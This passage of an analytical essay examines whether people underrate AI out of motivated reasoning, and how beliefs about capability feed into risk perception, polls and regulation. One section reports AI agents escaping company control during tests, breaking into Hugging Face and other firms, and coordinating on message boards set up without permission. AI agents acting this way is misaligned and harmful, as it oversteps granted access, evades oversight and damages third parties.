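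Their spending is even better evidence of what they believe. More than half of those who used AI for research disliked doing so, but DeepTech reports that over 60% of the users paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, on a student's or junior researcher's income. Few people would pay that much for a tool they dislike unless they thought it worked.

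Because the respondents volunteered, the survey can't measure how common these attitudes are. Unhappy people may have been more eager to answer, and people who dismissed AI entirely might have ignored a questionnaire about it. The survey does show that people can feel very threatened by AI and still take its abilities seriously.

### Whether expertise protects people

Expertise might protect people from motivated reasoning by helping them recognise good evidence, or make it worse by giving them better excuses. The best-known evidence for excuses comes from an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed about 1,100 Americans the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

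| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Patients did better without the cream, since 84% of those who didn't use it improved, compared with 75% of those who did. The largest number makes the cream look effective, and people who were good with numbers were more likely to notice that it wasn't. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the results of a gun-control law, with crime in place of the rash. In this version, people who were good with numbers were much better at finding the right answer when it suited their politics, and this gap was larger for them than for people who were bad with numbers. They seem to have done the harder calculation mainly when they disliked the easy answer.

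Later attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. There may also be an innocent explanation. Numerate people may have read more about gun control and so had better reason to check a surprising answer.

Whether experts underrate AI may depend on what they are experts in. Knowing about AI seems to help. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave the AI progress that occurred more than twice the probability that superforecasters gave it, and Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI generally rated it as more capable. Expertise in the task that AI is taking over may help less. In Logg and colleagues' study, for example, national security professionals discounted an algorithm's advice. These findings don't show that anyone was motivated to underrate AI.

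Superforecasters are experts in a task that AI may take over. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked when AI would beat their benchmark. Good Judgment, a superforecasting company, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' answers, and that the institute's summary left out nuances in its full report. Good Judgment has long argued for combining superforecasters with AI, and it would benefit if clients agreed, but anyone can check its objection by comparing the summary with the report.

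Mathematicians may have been unusually quick to accept what AI can do because their subject leaves little room for excuses. Once a computer has checked a proof and an expert has confirmed that it proves the intended statement, skeptics can dispute little except the result's value. Therapists and teachers have no such check for an AI's advice to a patient or its lesson plan. They can find real faults in nearly any example, as they could in a colleague's work, and experience makes them better at finding faults.

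## Effects on risk perception and policy

A person who doesn't believe that AI can do something has little reason to fear what it might do with that ability, or to want a law against it. If most people reason this way, motivated denial could leave a country unprepared for AI. That conclusion holds only if beliefs about capability affect how much risk people see, and the risk they see affects which policies they support.

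### Doubting the ability and fearing the harm

Let C stand for "AI can do a certain thing", such as carry out a large cyberattack by itself, and H for a serious harm. The probability of the harm is

$$P(H) = P(C)\,P(H\mid C) + P(\neg C)\,P(H\mid \neg C)$$

For some harms, the second term is nearly zero. If only a very capable AI could wipe out humanity, someone who halves their estimate of P(C) should also halve their estimate of that risk. For other harms, the second term may be larger. A hospital's diagnostic software, for instance, does patients the most harm if it doesn't work.

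People therefore hold all four combinations of belief. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The examples of Sam Altman and Yann LeCun below come from podcast interviews that Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed in *Why They Disagree*. The last example is the "stochastic parrots" paper by Bender, Gebru and their co-authors.

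| | Worried about serious harm | Not very worried |
|---|---|---|
| Rates AI's abilities highly | Hubinger thinks AI could kill everyone | Altman expected AI to eliminate some jobs but make society better and richer |
| Thinks people overrate AI | The "stochastic parrots" paper argued that language models don't understand text, and warned of bias and environmental costs | LeCun thinks language models lack a real grasp of the physical world, and called catastrophic risks overstated |

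Of these four, only LeCun combined doubts about AI's abilities with a low estimate of the risk. He also gave other reasons for his optimism. For example, he expected people to have AI assistants that block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as spam filters block junk email.

A person's place in the table can also depend on which harm is being discussed. Altman was relaxed about jobs in that interview, but by September 2026 he had joined Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk in calling for slower development of advanced AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). So accusing someone of denying AI's risks, as Futrelle's title does, is different from accusing them of denying its capabilities.

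### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

If disputes about AI's risks came from denial of what AI can already do, the two sides should often disagree about present facts. Koçak and colleagues found that they seldom do. They used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026, sorting the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, giving 9,182 pairs, and looked for the root disagreements, those that didn't follow from another disagreement. They did the same for arguments about jobs.

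| Type of claim | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Factual claims were the most common type of premise, but they made up a much smaller share of the root disagreements. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the current state of the technology but disagreed about whether its abilities would grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

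This is some evidence against denial of present capabilities as the cause, at least among podcast guests, who know far more about AI than most people. It is weaker evidence against wishful thinking in general, because ten of the optimists relied on the claim that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. That claim is a forecast about capability, and wishful thinking could have biased it without any denial of present facts. Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why the speakers argued as they did. They relied on language models to identify the disagreements, although two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 arguments they checked at the extraction stage.

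A third debate, about AI companions, resembles the arguments over whether an AI's success "counts". Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that conversations with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't contest the measured benefits but preferred real human contact, so further demonstrations of what the app can do wouldn't settle their disagreement.

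### How many Americans are alarmed

The number of Americans who seem to fear extinction depends heavily on the question. In a YouGov poll of 1,604 adult citizens that ended on June 1, 2026, 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% disagreed. When Quinnipiac University asked in September how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults that month, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

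These answers can all be consistent, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may be very concerned about it and would still disagree that everyone will die. The jump from 22% in June to 73% in September is therefore not evidence that opinion changed.

Support for regulation is higher than any of these figures. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development, and 9% opposed it. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% put innovation first.

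Fear of extinction can't explain all of that support. A quarter of Quinnipiac's respondents were not so concerned or not at all concerned about human survival, but only 14% of all respondents did not support the safety standards. So at least 11% of the sample, or over two-fifths of the unconcerned respondents, supported the standards.

Independent standards appeal to people with opposite views of AI's abilities. People who think AI is dangerously powerful want tests that could stop a release, while people who think companies are selling unreliable products want tests that would expose them. Low estimates of capability therefore need not weaken support for independent standards, and might strengthen it.

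A pause in AI development makes most sense to people who expect AI to become much more powerful. In the Politico poll, 48% chose the view that AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue for its benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

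Some of the strongest figures come from organisations that want regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) draws on a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, who chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of respondents favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Quinnipiac's results are similar enough that the sponsors' interests probably don't explain much of these findings.

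### Low estimates and high alarm together

In YouGov's June poll, 43% of respondents said AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% said it was about the same and 17% said it was better. In the same poll, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly. Because 43% and 65% add up to 108%, at least 8% of respondents must have said both that AI was worse than humans and that it was advancing too quickly. If the two answers were unrelated, about 28% would have given both.

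Differences between age groups suggest that low estimates of AI's abilities do not make people calm about it. Adults aged 45 and over were more likely than younger adults to rate AI's thinking as worse than humans' (47% compared with 38%), but less likely to think AI was advancing at about the right pace (18% compared with 28%). Experience with AI may explain both differences. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be entirely or mostly negative. Among those who had seen AI in use but never used it themselves, the figure was 62%. People who avoid AI may learn about it mainly from bad news, or may avoid it because they already think it harmful.

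People can doubt AI's intelligence and still worry about it for several ordinary reasons. Someone who says "too quickly" may think that AI is still behind humans but catching up too fast. People also worry about misuse, and a criminal can do a lot of damage with a system that reasons worse than the average adult. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

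Doubts about AI's inner life can even add to the worry. In the June YouGov poll, which quoted several statements by public figures without naming them, 83% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI doesn't know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Someone who agrees with this and also believes that AI can do almost any job has good reason to object when a company puts AI in charge of a nursing home.

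Much of the apparent paradox comes from treating every low rating as denial. The June poll shows that low ratings and alarm coexist, but it doesn't measure how many of the low ratings were motivated.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Futrelle recounts that Anthropic then disclosed that its own agents had broken into four companies, and Meta that its agents had broken into one. In late August, outside investigators reported that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the Hugging Face attack on message boards they had set up without permission. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also targeted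 RubyGems, a code repository that programmers across the industry rely on, but called their actions "benign".

These incidents were a kind of natural experiment because they demonstrated both an ability and a danger. If believing that AI is more capable makes people more alarmed, and people heard about the incidents, polls from September should show more alarm than earlier ones.

Several polls from before the break-ins give a baseline. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI in early May, as Fox News had in January, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported an earlier Fox News poll on whether to develop AI carefully or rapidly. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) covered Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults. After the break-ins,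 AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Labow (2026) reports that poll in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

| Opinion | Before the disclosures | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 59% (Fox News, January), 71% (YouGov, early May), 65% (YouGov, June 1) | 64% (AP-NORC) |
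| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | 55% (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% (Quinnipiac) |
| Caution matters more than speed or leadership | 8 in 10 voters (Fox News, December 2025) | 81% (Quinnipiac) |

None of these measures rose clearly. The comparison on daily life is the best of the three because the same pollster asked about the same thing both times, but its two-point difference could easily be chance. The others mix pollsters and wordings. Even YouGov's drop from 71% to 65% within a month may partly reflect the answer options, since the May answers add up to 100%, while 12% of people in June picked none of the three answers.

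However, YouGov titled its report on a September 18 to 21 poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Both findings could be right, because break-ins at software companies hardly affect most people's daily lives. Someone could therefore begin to take AI's risks more seriously without changing their answer to Quinnipiac's question.

Opinion may also have had little room to move. Eight in ten voters already preferred caution in December 2025. A person who thought in May that AI was moving too fast could only give the same answer in September, however much the news shocked them. Before the break-ins, alarm had risen by some measures and not by others. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who said AI would do more harm than good rose 11 points in the year to March, but Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited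 about AI in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier.

The parties may have moved in opposite directions. In YouGov's June poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the later AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump resisted a slowdown during those months over concerns that China would gain an advantage. Some Republicans may have followed him, though the change of pollster could also account for the wider gap. Trump's position doesn't involve denying AI's capabilities, because a country would have no reason to fear falling behind in a technology that doesn't work.

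Even a clear rise would have been hard to interpret. In the same weeks, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly warned about extinction, and candidates were campaigning for the midterm elections. Pollsters would have needed to interview the same people in June and September and ask which of these events they had heard about.

In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26% dismissed the warnings as marketing meant to make the companies' products look powerful. Distrust of companies makes that a reasonable suspicion about a speech. The marketing explanation is much weaker for the break-ins, because a company doesn't obviously gain by admitting that its product attacked another business, and outside investigators documented what happened.

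### Experiments on the chain

Unlike a poll, an experiment that gives a random half of its participants new information can show whether changing people's beliefs about AI would change the policies they want. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, which reports four experiments on 2,702 American adults. They described an invented assistant called Corion, which does calculations, solves problems and summarises information.

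In the first experiment, 254 participants read one of two descriptions of Corion. In one, Corion could switch itself on, act independently and change its goals. When a breeze cooled the room, it gave up its calculations and began reading about wind. In the other, Corion could do none of this and stayed off until someone needed it. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how harmful AI in general might be and how strongly they supported bans on certain advanced kinds of AI.

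Participants who read about the autonomous Corion rated AI as more harmful, by about half a point (0.28 standard deviations). Their support for bans was only 0.12 standard deviations higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In two larger experiments, autonomy again raised perceived harm slightly and had no significant effect on support for bans. Describing Corion as sentient, or able to feel, raised support for bans in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth.

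It would be easy to conclude that the link from risk to policy is broken, but the experiments were too small to show that. People who saw more harm in AI did support bans more, with a correlation of 0.51 in the first experiment. If that correlation reflects cause and effect, then raising perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations should raise support for bans by about

$$0.28 \times 0.51 \approx 0.14$$

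standard deviations, very close to the 0.12 that Pauketat and colleagues observed. In the fourth experiment, with 1,451 participants, autonomy raised perceived harm by only about 0.1 standard deviations. The expected effect on policy was therefore about 0.06, too small for a study of that size to detect reliably. The correlation may also exaggerate the link, since a general dislike of technology would lead people both to see harm in AI and to want bans.

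The experiments test the first link only indirectly. Corion did the same work in both descriptions, so participants learned that it was more independent, not more capable. The bans were also unusual and included a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans". People who reject that ban might still welcome independent safety tests.

Two experiments on jobs gave people something closer to ordinary information about capability. The one that told German workers how automatable their occupations were supports a link from beliefs about capability to worry and then to personal plans, but not to votes. In the American one, a forecast for 2060 worried people more than one for 2026, but the forecasts made no significant difference to support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income. People who doubt a forecast have no reason to change their politics because of it.

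A film of a current model completing a week of software work would be a stronger treatment than any of these texts. Before asking about risk and policy, researchers would need to check that the film had changed what viewers thought AI could do. Judging by the effect sizes Pauketat and colleagues found, the study would also need several thousand viewers.

### Capability claims in arguments about law

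Opponents of regulation sometimes use the reductive argument that AI is only maths. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen described AI as "math – code – computers", built and controlled by people, and called the idea that it will decide to kill humanity a category error. He also promised every child an AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator. He used the argument to deny that AI has motives, not to play down what it can do, which places him in the same cell of the table as Altman on jobs.

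Some podcast guests in Koçak and colleagues' study similarly argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people designed it and it did not evolve. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also code that people had built, and they still got out of the company's control. "It is only maths" also fails as an objection to regulation, because governments restrict the sale of missiles without restricting the maths used in their guidance systems.

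LeCun has argued that AI is not capable enough to justify urgency. In May 2024, when a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people, LeCun replied that we first needed a hint of a design for "a system smarter than a house cat". The comparison is hard to assess because a chatbot can write software but lacks a cat's physical abilities. LeCun's reply also doesn't account for the time that preparation takes. If a legislature needs three years to set up a competent regulator, and AI abilities grow several-fold in one year, waiting until a dangerous system exists means having no regulator when it arrives.

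Politicians have overstated AI's abilities as well. In March 2023, the American senator Chris Murphy wrote that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry without being programmed to. "Something is coming. We aren't ready," he added. AI researchers replied that this was badly wrong, because ChatGPT had learned about chemistry from text its developers trained it on and had not decided to learn anything. Murphy's call to prepare may have been sensible, but his error made it easier for opponents to dismiss.

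People with high estimates of AI's power disagree about policy. Hubinger's colleagues cite those estimates as a reason for caution, while Trump, who is concerned about China, treats them as a reason for speed. Correcting everyone's beliefs about capability would therefore leave much of the political argument unresolved.

### How a small error can reverse a decision

A modest bias can still do a great deal of damage when a decision is close. Suppose that a government can protect its hospitals from a certain kind of AI cyberattack at a cost of 1, and that the attack would cost 20 if the hospitals were unprotected and nothing if they were protected. With a probability p of attack, protection is worth buying if

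$$20p > 1, \quad\text{that is, if } p > 0.05$$

An official thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can carry out such an attack and, if it can, a 20% chance that somebody will use it. The probability of an attack is therefore 10%. The expected loss without protection is 2, so the official should pay 1 for protection.

If the official finds the idea of such an AI unwelcome and lowers the 50% to 15%, the probability of an attack falls to 3% and the expected loss to 0.6, so protection no longer seems worth buying. If 10% was the right figure, not buying protection costs the country 2 on average instead of 1. The bias needn't be large to change the decision. A motive term of −1 in Thaler's model, the one used earlier for a translator who feared being replaced, would by itself cut 10% to about 4%, which is below the threshold.

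The same bias often doesn't change the decision. An official who cuts an estimate from 60% to 20% makes a much larger error but still buys the protection, because 20% is still above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how well the protection works. If the protection prevented only half the damage, it would be worth buying only for estimates above 10%, and an unbiased official would be undecided. Denial therefore does the most harm when preparation costs little, the possible loss is large and the unbiased estimate is only slightly above the threshold.

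### The cost of overrating AI

Overrating AI can lead people to rely on it too soon. In 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to advise businesses on local rules. Journalists at The Markup found the following year that it wrongly advised that it was legal for employers to take a share of their workers' tips and for landlords to turn away tenants with housing vouchers. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that it had produced with the help of AI. The report cited sources that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

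Companies can also cut staff because they overestimate what AI can do. The payments firm Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later the company was recruiting people for customer service again, and its chief executive admitted that its focus on cost had lowered quality. The harm would have been greater if hospitals had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, because new ones take many years to train.

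The arithmetic of the cyberattack also applies to an agency that wants to stop having people check an AI system's decisions on benefits. Suppose the agency would save 1 by dropping the checks but lose 20 if the system proved unreliable. Dropping them is worthwhile only if the chance that the system is unreliable is below 5%. A manager who honestly estimates that chance at 10% should keep the checks, but one who wants the savings badly enough to call it 3% will drop them, at an expected loss of 2 to save 1.
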